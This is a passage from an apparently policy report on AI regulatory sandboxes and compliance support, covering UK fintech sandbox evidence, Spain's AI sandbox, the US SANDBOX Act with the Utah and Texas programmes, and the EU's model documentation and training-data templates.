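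The gains went mostly to firms less than five years old. They were larger for venture capital, which specialist investors put into young companies, and participants attracted more first-time investors, particularly from the United States. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance gained less. This suggests that the case officer's legal advice helped the other firms, and it is the closest the study comes to showing that a sandbox lowers the cost of finding out what the law requires.

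Much of the extra money came too early for legal advice to explain it. The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and had faded after about two years. Since the test lasted six months, many investors were committing money before anyone knew the result. They seem to have treated admission as a certificate of quality. The extra capital is therefore not evidence that testing made the products safer, and Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to measure the effect on consumers or on financial stability.

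*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, adds that participants were more likely than comparable firms to still be in business and patented substantially more. Survival is a better measure of successful entry than one round of funding. But if the comparable firms were never admitted to the sandbox, a regulator that was good at picking firms would see higher survival among participants even if the sandbox did nothing to help them.

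### Evidence that the regulator mostly picked well

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and reached a less favourable conclusion. They matched each participant with a high-growth start-up in the same industry and founded in the same year. They then tested separately whether participants differed from the matched firms, which they call screening, and whether participants did better after entering than before, which they call momentum.

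They found that sandboxes did some screening, but found no evidence that firms benefited from entering. Participants had 22 employees on average, against 11 at the matched firms, and raised capital in 17.4% of quarters, against 12.8%. But participants had raised capital in 19.6% of quarters before they entered and in 16.2% afterwards, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Their assets, liabilities and staff numbers didn't change significantly after entry either. The researchers also compared early participants with later ones, much as Cornelli and colleagues had done, and still found no benefit.

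Hellmann and colleagues think the disagreement may come partly from how the two statistical models treat firm characteristics such as age. The data also differ a lot. Participants raised capital in about 6% of quarters in the earlier study and 17% in this one, which covered only young firms in the three years on either side of entry.

The second study also had just 38 participants in its fundraising analysis, so its margin of error is wide. Its reported coefficient and t-statistic imply that the true change in the quarterly chance of raising capital could be anything from a fall of about 8 percentage points to a rise of about 6. The 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found is well within that range, so although Hellmann and colleagues didn't find a benefit, they can't rule out a modest one.

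The two studies are consistent with a sandbox that gave firms a moderate, temporary boost and whose participants were already stronger than most. Hellmann and colleagues quote interviews by the consultancy Deloitte in which participating firms said that acceptance had made them more credible to investors and customers.

The most interesting finding on market entry is that more high-growth start-ups appeared in an industry two to three quarters after a firm from that industry entered the sandbox. After a year, more of the industry's other firms were also raising money. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that start-ups outside the sandbox copied solutions the FCA had accepted. Their example is the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, a website where the public can buy shares in start-ups. The FCA agreed that the platform's investors could certify their own suitability through short online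 tutorials and quizzes, so founders of similar platforms could later expect the regulator to accept the same method.

This evidence is fragile because the effect was statistically significant at only some of the time horizons tested, and the FCA may have favoured industries that were about to grow anyway. But if the effect is real, a sandbox helps entry largely by letting other firms see what the regulator accepts. An AI Act sandbox may show them less, since participants can refuse to let the authority publish their exit reports.

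### What sandboxes cost regulators and firms

The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) reviewed 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 countries. It found several benefits, especially for regulators who wanted to understand new technology, but called sandboxes "highly resource intensive". Estimates of the cost of developing and running one ranged from $25,000 to $1 million, and many policymakers had significantly underestimated this cost. The FCA had nearly 100 staff working on fintech, though not all of them worked on the sandbox.

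About a quarter of regulators launched a sandbox without first studying whether it made sense, and some then received few applications or none. In Australia, firms only had to notify the regulator to use the sandbox, but the conditions on what they could test were so restrictive that only one start-up used it in its first seven months.

Entering a sandbox can take a firm months. PrivyID, an Indonesian company, wanted to test digital signatures for credit card applications in the central bank's sandbox. It went through a detailed interview, a series of checks and many short-notice requests for further documents, and waited six months for permission to start. Over a year of testing, PrivyID and its partners processed signatures for more than 50,000 applications, and approval took 15 minutes instead of three to five days. PrivyID already sold signature technology to banks, but a start-up with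 no sales might not have survived the wait.

The World Bank found mixed evidence on whether sandboxes help innovative firms enter a market. Evidence on competition was also mixed, partly because a sandbox can disadvantage the firms left outside. The World Bank contrasts sandboxes with innovation offices, where a regulator answers firms' questions without supervising a trial. In one survey, innovation offices had helped 2,163 firms and sandboxes 180.

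Answering a question is a much smaller service than six months with a case officer, so these figures don't show that the offices did twelve times as much good, though many firms may need only an answer. In Singapore, three quarters of the applications to the financial regulator's sandbox ended with the firm withdrawing or going ahead without the sandbox. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern draws on World Bank findings and writes that sandboxes help "the chosen few, not the many".

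### Spain's twelve systems and sixteen guides

Spain created its AI sandbox by Royal Decree 817/2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act. According to the law firm ECIJA (2024), a government resolution of 20 December 2024 opened the first call for participants, which covered only high-risk systems. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024) took applications from 23 December to 23 January and scheduled an information day for 9 January. A firm that waited for the information day had two weeks left to apply, a deadline that is harder to meet for a ten-person start-up than for a company with a compliance department.

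The sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. It seems to have been more like a training programme than the British trials were. The *Manual de checklist de guías de requisitos* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, describes the sandbox as a "theoretical" test environment centred on training, support and advice about the Act, though ECIJA's note also mentions implementing and evaluating systems. Either way, the Act's high-risk requirements did not apply in 2025, so participants were preparing for future obligations.

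This limits what we can learn from Spain about market entry. The FCA gave its participants a restricted right to trade that they could not otherwise have had, and that right probably mattered to investors. Spanish firms were already free to sell their systems, so the sandbox could only help them prepare for later rules. Spain also had only one cohort, so there are no later entrants to compare it with. To judge the effect on entry, an evaluator would need to know how many of the 12 systems reached the market, how much their developers saved on legal advice, and how similar applicants fared after being rejected.

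Spain's first round included no frontier models, so it also provides little evidence about the catastrophic-risk duties. A developer advised on how to document a recruitment tool or check its training data does not learn how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, or how to protect the model's weights from theft.

The sandbox's main public product is a set of 16 guides. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2025) announced them on 11 December 2025, and the minister, Óscar López, said they resulted from the sandbox. AESIA (2025) presents them as the result of what it learned in the sandbox and intends them for other companies that develop, sell or use AI systems.

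ECIJA's *AESIA publishes 16 guidelines for implementing the European AI Regulation* (2025) divides the guides into introductory, technical and self-assessment material, covering subjects such as risk management and data governance. One of them, AESIA's *Guía práctica y ejemplos para entender el Reglamento de IA*, explains the Act through invented examples of high-risk systems and helps answer the questions participants raised most often during the pilot.

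This resembles the process that Hellmann and colleagues think helped outsiders in Britain. Twelve developers ask questions, the regulator works out answers, and every other firm can read them for free. Extra readers add almost no work for AESIA, whereas each extra place in a sandbox takes up more of its staff's time. The guides also explain the Act's requirements without removing any, so they fit the definition of compliance support.

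AESIA's guidelines have limits for a firm that relies on them. The lawyer Valín points out in *New AESIA guidelines to support compliance with the AI Act* that their recommendations are not binding. Reading them also does not give a firm the protection from fines that the AI Act offers sandbox participants. AESIA published them seven months before the Omnibus amended the Act, so anyone using the original versions has to check them against the current text. Firms that volunteer for supervision are probably better prepared than most, so the questions they asked may not be the ones that trouble the least prepared.

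### How many new firms a dozen places can reach

A sandbox can affect entry across a sector only if it reaches a sizable share of the sector's new firms. That share is the number of sandbox places that go to new firms each year, divided by the number of new firms each year that could use a place.

The table shows what share of new firms a country would reach by admitting one cohort of 12 a year, both if new firms got all the places and if half went to established companies or public bodies. The numbers of new firms are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

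| New firms a year that could use a place | Share reached with 6 places | Share reached with 12 places |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12% | 24% |
| 200 | 3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Even the British sandbox, with cohorts twice as large, reached only a small part of its sector. Cornelli and colleagues randomly sampled about 1,400 fintech firms outside it, so the 111 participants in all five cohorts made up at most about 7% of the total.

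The effect on entry is smaller than the share of new firms reached, because some participants would have succeeded anyway. In the middle row, there are 6 places for 200 new firms. Suppose two of the six would have reached the market without help. If the sandbox raised the six firms' chances by half, as Cornelli and colleagues found it did for the chance of a funding deal, three would reach the market, and the country would gain one additional firm a year. That could be worth the money if the sandbox is cheap, but a policy meant to keep a whole sector open to newcomers would need to reach many more, which a dozen places a year can do only if the authority publishes what it learns.

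Small cohorts also make a sandbox's effects hard to detect. An evaluator might compare 12 participants with 12 closely similar firms outside the sandbox and find that 11 participants reached the market, against six of the outsiders. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a probability of about 7% that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in either direction. That misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which the result would meet only if all 12 participants succeeded. To get a larger sample, an authority could pool several years of cohorts or combine its data with other countries', provided that all the data covered the same outcomes.

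The number of places would hardly matter for developers of the most capable models, because so few companies provide models with systemic risk that a sandbox with a dozen places could probably take all the small ones at once. But that would leave no comparable firms outside, so nobody could measure the effect on entry as the British studies tried to. An evaluator would have to examine each project to see whether the supervised tests found dangers that the developer had missed, and whether the developer fixed them before release.

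## Sandboxes that suspend the rules: the US SANDBOX Act and state programmes

Under the AI Act, a firm in a sandbox can avoid a fine if it follows the authority's advice, but the law still applies to it. In the United States, a sandbox often means that the government temporarily stops applying a rule to the participant. The National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) lists guidance, faster authorisation and targeted waivers among what a sandbox may offer. A waiver differs from guidance because it exempts a firm from a rule for a limited time instead of helping the firm comply.

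One Utah statute, as amended by the Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), offers two kinds of agreement. Under a joint interpretation agreement, the state's AI office and the relevant agency clarify how an existing law applies to a firm's product, and the firm must obey that law. Under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the firm may use its product "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with" it.

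Some agreements keep a law in force but give the company time to fix a breach without penalty. In December 2024, Utah signed one with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellness app for teenagers. The therapist licensing law still applies to ElizaChat. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*, the company has 30 days to fix the problem if the app has conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold.

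A sandbox is mostly support if the authority can still order a participant to stop doing what the rule forbids. It is an exemption if the agreement permits that conduct, however closely officials watch.

### What the SANDBOX Act would do

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, introduced the *SANDBOX Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in September 2025. The bill would have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) run a federal programme of waivers. OSTP advises the president on science and does not regulate any industry.

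Any person under federal jurisdiction could apply if they had a business incorporated or based in the United States, or planned to set one up within 180 days of signing an agreement. The bill sets no size limit for applicants and gives no preference to small firms. It covers products that contain AI "in whole or in part" and any business model or production method that uses AI, so companies that use AI could apply, as well as those that develop it.

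An applicant could ask for any "covered provision" to be waived or modified. The term includes federal agencies' rules, even those that Congress ordered an agency to write, as well as associated guidance and even published answers to frequently asked questions. It excludes state laws and laws passed by Congress.

The OSTP Director would have 14 days to pass each application to the agencies responsible for the rules. Each agency would then have 90 days to approve or refuse it, with one possible 30-day extension. If an agency did not answer in time, the Director would presume it had no objection, and could proceed. An agency that refused would have to explain which risks it foresaw, how likely they were and why it could not approve part of the request.

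The applicant could then appeal to the Director, who would have 60 days to decide whether the appeal addressed the agency's concerns. The Director could therefore grant a waiver that the responsible agency had refused. The Director could also propose waivers and, as the text reads, would then judge the response to the agency's objections. Any firm could apply to use a waiver the Director had proposed, whereas an ordinary waiver would cover only the firm that requested it.

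A waiver would last two years, and the firm could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The Director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the firm had broken its agreement and could not fix the breach. Each year the Director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because firms had operated safely without them. Congress could act on the list through a fast procedure that would limit House debate to two hours, so a waiver might lead to the permanent repeal of a rule.

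In return, applicants would have to describe the reasonably foreseeable risks of lifting each rule, including risks to health and safety, physical damage to consumers' property or assets, and unfair or deceptive trade practices. They would also have to explain how they would reduce these risks and show why the benefits were greater. Before selling anything under a waiver, a firm would have to tell consumers publicly that the product was a temporary demonstration and, where applicable, that it might not work as intended. It would have to report harmful incidents to the government within 72 hours. Consumers would keep their existing rights to sue for actual damages.

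This paperwork is itself a fixed cost. A start-up would need someone to find every rule in its way, name every agency with jurisdiction and write at least three reports in two years. The Director may help applicants with the form, but a company with a Washington legal department would find the process much easier.

The bill has made little progress. The latest action that the bill tracker Legisletter lists in *S. 2750* is referral to the Senate Commerce Committee, on the day Cruz introduced the bill. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for AI sandboxes as part of a wider legislative framework, according to *White House Pushes Congress to Override State AI Laws* (Reyner, 2026). But Democrats won both chambers in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Pending bills lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so Cruz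 would have to reintroduce his in a Senate that his party no longer controls.

### The programmes already running in Utah and Texas

Utah's legislature created its AI office and sandbox in 2024. A sandbox agreement adjusts one specific rule and leaves all other rules in force, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. To qualify, a firm must show technical skill, enough money to meet its obligations during the test, a workable plan for monitoring risks and a suitably limited trial. It must also show that consumers could gain substantially. The office says the likely benefits must outweigh the risks, but the statute requires only potential benefits that "may outweigh" them.

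According to the *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy tries to make the product misbehave before signing an agreement. Applicants whose products use generative AI also hand over their own test cases. The office then audits the trial and can end it at any time, for any reason.

At least seven companies have signed mitigation agreements, all for health or wellness services. Deseret News (2026) names ElizaChat and Dentacor, a mobile dental service. Two others, Doctronic and Legion Health, use AI to renew prescriptions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more agreements from October 2026, with Expect Fitness, August AI and Nolla Health.

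Under its agreement with August AI, for example, Utah's licensing division has temporarily agreed not to enforce parts of the state's pharmacy, nursing, medical and telehealth laws against the company. August AI's system checks a patient's identity and records, screens for drug interactions and signs of suicidal thinking, and authorises refills of 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a prescription or change a dose. At first, a licensed prescriber reviews each refill before it reaches the patient. In later phases, the review comes afterwards.

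Texas included a sandbox in its 2025 AI law, and the programme began in January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), participants can test an AI system without a state licence or registration, and neither the attorney general nor a state agency can punish them for breaking a waived law during the test. Participants must report every quarter on performance, risks and user feedback.

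Texas cannot waive its AI law's core prohibitions. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* lists bans on AI designed to manipulate behaviour, discriminate or make deepfakes that exploit children. The Department of Information Resources, which runs the sandbox, must tell the legislature each year how many participants are testing systems, but no count seems to be public yet.

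| | SANDBOX Act (proposed) | Utah | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials can set aside | Federal agencies' rules and guidance | State laws and rules | State laws and regulations, apart from the AI law's core prohibitions |
| Who must approve | The responsible agency, or the OSTP Director on appeal | The AI office and the responsible agency | The Department of Information Resources and any responsible agency |
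| First period | 2 years | Up to 12 months | Up to 36 months |
| Extensions | Four, of 2 years each | Two, of 12 months each | For good cause, with no stated limit |
| Firms so far | None | At least seven | No public count |
| Preference for small firms | None | None | None |

Utah's requirement that firms have enough money may even count against a young company. The requirement has a sensible purpose, since a firm that runs out of cash during a trial can't look after its patients, but it makes Utah's sandbox a poor substitute for the EU's, which offers SMEs free places and priority.

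### Whether old rules block new products

Cruz argues that federal agencies wrote many of their rules before anyone imagined the products those rules now obstruct. He said in a hearing statement that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe, build, and compete" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz*). Lawfare, a website on law and security, describes examples from business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax lenders' duty to explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to interpret. The Business Roundtable wanted to exempt generative AI from 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models. Another group pointed to transport rules that assume a human operator.

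The bill would treat these cases differently. A bank could ask for relief from the 2011 guidance, because guidance is a covered provision. But a lender that obtained a waiver of the agency's rule would still have to give rejected applicants reasons, because a statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires them.

Utah's prescription pilots fit the sponsors' argument better. A law that reserves prescribing to licensed humans keeps an AI company's product off the market rather than raising the company's costs by 1% or 3%, and no template or helpdesk can change that. There is also a public need, as Utah's AI office estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. At the October launch, the strategy chief of Intermountain Health, a hospital group, said he expected up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new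 agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

A waiver can therefore help a firm enter a market when support cannot. It can also disadvantage competitors outside the sandbox, because they must still obey the rule.

### The criticism that the waiver has no natural limits

In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 report from the progressive think tank Center for American Progress, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner call the bill "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" under the guise of promoting innovation. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, Goodwin also expects the White House to give individual businesses "nearly limitless exemptions".

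The bill's definitions support much of this. A chemical plant that schedules its production with AI uses a production method that relies on AI "in part". Its owner could ask for a waiver of a pollution rule that has nothing to do with AI, if the application gave a reason the method needed the waiver. The agency could refuse, but the Director could overrule it.

The bill's text does not exclude the largest companies either. In endorsements that the Senate Commerce Committee published under the title *WTAS*, Meta praised the bill's "broad scope", saying it could benefit a wide range of business practices and technologies, "not just a select few". That is a fair reply to the complaint that sandboxes help only a handful of firms. But this breadth also means that the bill is not specifically a policy for small developers, who could have to compete for officials' attention with the companies they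 hope to challenge.

A coalition letter on the Writers Guild of America's website argues that ten years is far longer than any pilot could need a waiver. Utah's three-year limit supports this objection, since even trials with real patients have to fit within it.

Cruz answers, in Briefly's *Senator Cruz pitches two-year waiver on AI rules*, that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that people who make or use AI "still have to follow the same laws as everyone else". That is true of statutes and of every rule outside the waiver, but not of the waived rule, because a participant that kept to its agreement would face no civil or criminal enforcement of it.

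The bill partly addresses Goodwin's further complaint of little transparency and oversight. OSTP would have to name every participant in an annual report to Congress, and courts could review an agency's recorded decision. But if an agency missed its deadline, courts would have no recorded decision to review, and a small agency with many applications could easily miss its deadline.

Members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board made a similar complaint about expertise, criticising the state for starting the first prescription pilot without their input. Zach Boyd, the head of the state's AI office, now says that Utah is bringing in more expertise and more of the people affected, and the new pilots have third-party evaluators, KPCW reports. Under Cruz's bill, the responsible federal agency would review each request to waive its rules, and no waiver would take effect until the agency's head had signed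 a written agreement with the firm. But the Director could overturn the agency's refusal on appeal, and the bill does not say whether the agency's head could then decline to sign.

### Could a sandbox waive a catastrophic-risk duty?

The SANDBOX Act covers only federal rules, so it could not waive the duties in California's SB 53 or Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Because Congress has not yet imposed comparable duties, a federal waiver would remove little today.

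That could change. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would require large frontier developers to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress wrote such duties into a statute, a waiver under Cruz's bill could not lift them. But lawmakers often leave the details to an agency, and an agency rule on which tests a developer must run or how it must protect its model weights would be a covered provision. Any developer, including the largest, could ask for a waiver from that rule.

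The bill's safeguards are poorly suited to this kind of risk. It defines a health and safety risk as one that is "likely to cause" injury, death or serious damage to health. A model with a 1% chance of helping someone kill thousands of people would not meet that definition on any ordinary reading. An applicant would still have to describe other kinds of reasonably foreseeable risk, but the agency must weigh benefits only against the three kinds the bill lists. The 72-hour reporting duty covers harm to consumers' health and safety, so an attack whose victims had never used the product might not trigger it.

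Utah has no catastrophic-risk duty to waive. Boyd told legislators in September 2026 that his office was not recommending an "extinction threat plan", but that they could consider requiring companies to report their models' capabilities, according to KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* If legislators imposed that requirement, the office could relax it too, because the sandbox statute allows any law to be relaxed. The firm would still have to show that its trial was suitably limited, and the state could cancel the agreement immediately.

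Texas has no such duty either. Digital Policy Alert's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act was reintroduced to State House* records that an earlier version of the AI bill required developers to test high-risk systems before release, and that the next version dropped the requirement and introduced the sandbox. The sandbox covers training as well as testing, so a model developer could apply. The developer would have to prove that it complied with any federal AI law, so a federal catastrophic-risk duty would still apply.

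Texas could waive a future duty through its sandbox unless the legislature added that duty to the prohibitions the sandbox cannot suspend. Congress and Utah could protect future duties with a similar list. Such a list would not affect the prescription pilots, and the case for waiving outdated rules hardly applies to duties written specifically for advanced AI.

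## The EU's model documentation templates and AI Office guidance

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to record how they built each model, and its annexes list the required information in general terms. Without a template, a small developer would have to pay a lawyer to work out how much detail is enough, and then design its own document.

The EU has two templates for model providers. The *Model Documentation Form* is optional because it is part of the voluntary Code of Practice, but providers must keep the information it covers either way. The second template, for a public summary of training data, is compulsory.

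### What goes into the Model Documentation Form

The form combines tick boxes, numbers and short descriptions. Fifteen fields have a recommended length, from 20 words on the model's architecture to 400 on the training process, and together these come to about 3,000 words. The law firm Bristows, in *EU AI Act* (2025), infers from the recommended lengths that regulators expect only a concise summary.

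Some answers are for downstream providers, the firms that build products on the model. The rest are only for the authorities.

| Subject | For downstream providers | Only for the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, release dates, any earlier model it builds on | Proof that a copy is authentic |
| Architecture and size | General design, types of input and output, size range | Main design choices, exact number of parameters |
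| Distribution and licence | How to obtain the model, type of licence | Level of access through each channel, link to the licence |
| Uses | Intended uses, suitable products, hardware and software needed | Nothing further |
| Training process | Nothing | Main steps, and reasons for design choices |
| Data | Types, general origin, cleaning methods | Amount, how the developer obtained it, checks for illegal content and bias |
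| Compute and energy | Nothing | Training time, computation, energy |

The developer should give downstream providers their part of the documentation without waiting for a request. If they need more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, a developer that has signed the Code must normally reply within 14 days, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. This helps small firms that build on other companies' models, because they get the same basic facts as a large customer without negotiating for them.

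The other answers stay in the developer's files until the AI Office requests them, and the Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. National authorities must request them through the AI Office and often receive less precise figures. For example, they see only the order of magnitude of the training compute, while the AI Office gets two significant figures. These limits matter to a small developer because its training method may be its most valuable secret.

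### Filling in the form for a small developer

Suppose a company with 25 employees trains a text model with 8 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It sells access to the model online and keeps the weights private. Some of its answers might look like this:

| Field | Answer | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer that reads and writes text | A minute |
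| Number of parameters | 8.0 × 10^9 for the AI Office, "5B–15B" for customers | A minute |
| Intended uses | Customer service, translation, summarising documents | An hour, and a check against its terms of use |
| Computation | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | A short calculation |
| Training time | 16 days, or about 8,300 chip-days | Logs of the training run |
| Energy | 200 MWh | Meter readings from the data centre, or an estimate |
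| How it obtained the data | Up to 300 words on downloads, web crawling and purchases | Records from the first download onwards |
| Checks for unsuitable data | Up to 400 words on its filters | A record of each filter and where the company applied it |

The computation figure comes from a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. One chip running at 400 trillion operations a second would need about 8,300 days, so 512 chips would need about 16 days. The energy figure assumes that each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling. If the data centre won't supply the information needed for an estimate, the company can enter "N/A" and explain what is missing.

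The last two answers are the hardest to give. If the engineer who collected the data has left and nobody kept a log, the company may not know which filters it applied to which files. A template can show a new developer what to record before training begins, but it can't recover lost records. The company must also update the form when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after release.

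The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories a lower administrative burden but does not quantify it. As a rough illustration, an employee who costs €80 an hour and writes 100 words an hour would take 30 hours to write the 3,000 words of answers, at a cost of €2,400. At €2 per chip-hour, the training run would cost about €400,000, so writing the answers would add 0.6%. Reconstructing missing records could easily cost ten times as much as writing the answers. The template itself saves money mainly by replacing legal and design work.

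### The public summary of training data

Every provider of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of its training data, mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has sections on general information, data sources and data processing. The provider must post the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model, no later than the model's release.

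The general section is quick to complete. The company ticks the box for 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text, then gives the languages and the date of its newest data. If 5 trillion of its tokens came from free public datasets, it must name and link to each "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of those 5 trillion tokens (150 billion). It can describe the smaller ones in general terms.

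For data collected from the web, the company must identify its crawler, describe how the crawler treated paywalls and other barriers, and give the months of collection. It must also list the domains that supplied the most content. A large developer lists the top 10% of domains, while an SME lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If each took text from 40,000 domains, the large developer would list 4,000 and the SME would list 1,000.

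This concession probably saves an SME very little work. If the company recorded how much text came from each domain, it can produce either list in minutes. If it didn't, it has to go back through the data even for the shorter list. The SME mostly gains some secrecy about its sources, and owners of websites further down the list won't see their sites named.

The company must describe any use of customers' data and name any other model on the market whose output it used as training text. If it later trains the model on more data and the summary has to change, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Providers of models released before August 2025 may leave gaps where information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as they explain why. New developers don't get this exception, so they need to keep good records from the start.

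### Who has to fill in the templates

For many small firms, the most useful guidance may be that they don't have to produce model documentation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The company's model, at 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, is therefore covered, but a model that only transcribes speech is not, even if its training took more compute.

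The guidelines also help firms that adapt someone else's model, which normally become providers themselves only if their changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the company's model, that threshold is just under 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission expected at the time that few modifications would cross it. A firm that crosses it has to document only its own changes. But if the original was a model with systemic risk, the firm also takes on the catastrophic-risk duties in Article 55.

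Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because removing a model's safeguards may take very little further training. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the threshold of one-third of the original training compute is only an indication. The AI Office could therefore treat a dangerous modification as a new model even if it used little compute. This gives small firms less certainty than a fixed cut-off would, but a fixed cut-off would exempt some dangerous modifications.

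Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical information, don't need to complete the Model Documentation Form unless the model poses systemic risk. The licence can't ban commercial use or require payment above a certain number of users. These developers still have to publish the training summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption removes a duty rather than helping developers meet it. It depends on openness, not developer size, and doesn't change the Article 55 duties for models with systemic risk.

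The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a small firm can use them to predict what the AI Office will do.

### Help from the AI Office

A firm that is still unsure can use the AI Act Service Desk. The Commission launched it in October 2025, before its legal duty to provide an information platform took effect, according to RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk*. It includes a Compliance Checker, a questionnaire that indicates which duties may apply. *The EU's AI Act Compliance Checker & Explorer* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, also lists a searchable version of the Act, a timeline and an online helpdesk among its features.

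Unlike a sandbox, these tools don't limit how many developers can use them. But the European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* carried a beta label, and its indicative answers don't protect developers from fines. A questionnaire works well for simple matters, such as whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, but not for deciding whether an unusual safety test is good enough.

The European Commission also encourages model developers to contact the AI Office informally during training. It promises "particular consideration" to providers that had not released a systemic-risk model before August 2025, so that they can reach the market on time. This is one of the few commitments aimed at newcomers to the frontier. Giving these developers faster answers or more time for paperwork would leave their duties as strong as before, but letting them release a model before finishing the safety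 tests would weaken those duties.

The Act's simplified technical documentation for SMEs is less relevant to model developers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extended it to small mid-caps and that notified bodies must accept it. Those bodies assess high-risk AI systems, so the relief would help a firm selling recruitment software, for example. The trade association ACT welcomed the change as one its members had asked for. Small firms get no shorter Model Documentation Form, and the only part of the training summary reduced for them is the list of domains.

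### What signing the Code changes

The AI Office has been able to enforce model providers' duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, order corrections or a recall, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined up to three times that amount, although the fine depends on the gravity and duration of the breach.

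Signing the Code does not change these duties or powers, and even full adherence does not create a presumption of conformity. The AI Office checks mainly whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine for commitments they have carried out. A provider that doesn't sign must explain how it complies by other means, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information.

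A small developer probably benefits most from avoiding that comparison, which would need much of the legal work that the form saves. The AI Office also promised to be patient with signatories that hadn't carried out every commitment immediately, but Bristows notes that this grace period lasted only until August 2026.

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole Code, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The list includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other large companies, as well as much less prominent developers such as Pleias, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. Some small firms evidently find the Code manageable. But the list doesn't show how many small developers considered signing but decided against it, or whether the form saved the signatories any money.

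The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Mätzler, who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until then. The Office now expects providers to have their documents ready.

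### How well developers fill in the templates

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for training summaries in January 2026, about six months after the Commission published the template. They found four, none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They also assessed a document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model that closely resembled the template, but they were unsure whether Microsoft meant it as an official summary.

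The researchers divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the provider gave a contact address. They scored each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient and gave the important ones more weight. Transparency covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness covers whether readers can find and understand it.

| Model and developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
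|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

A public research initiative and an open collaboration project did far better than one of the world's largest companies. This suggests that small size does not prevent developers from completing the template. But the sample is tiny, and the four developers that published early were probably the most willing to be open. The researchers also worked from published documents, so they could not compare the answers with the training data.

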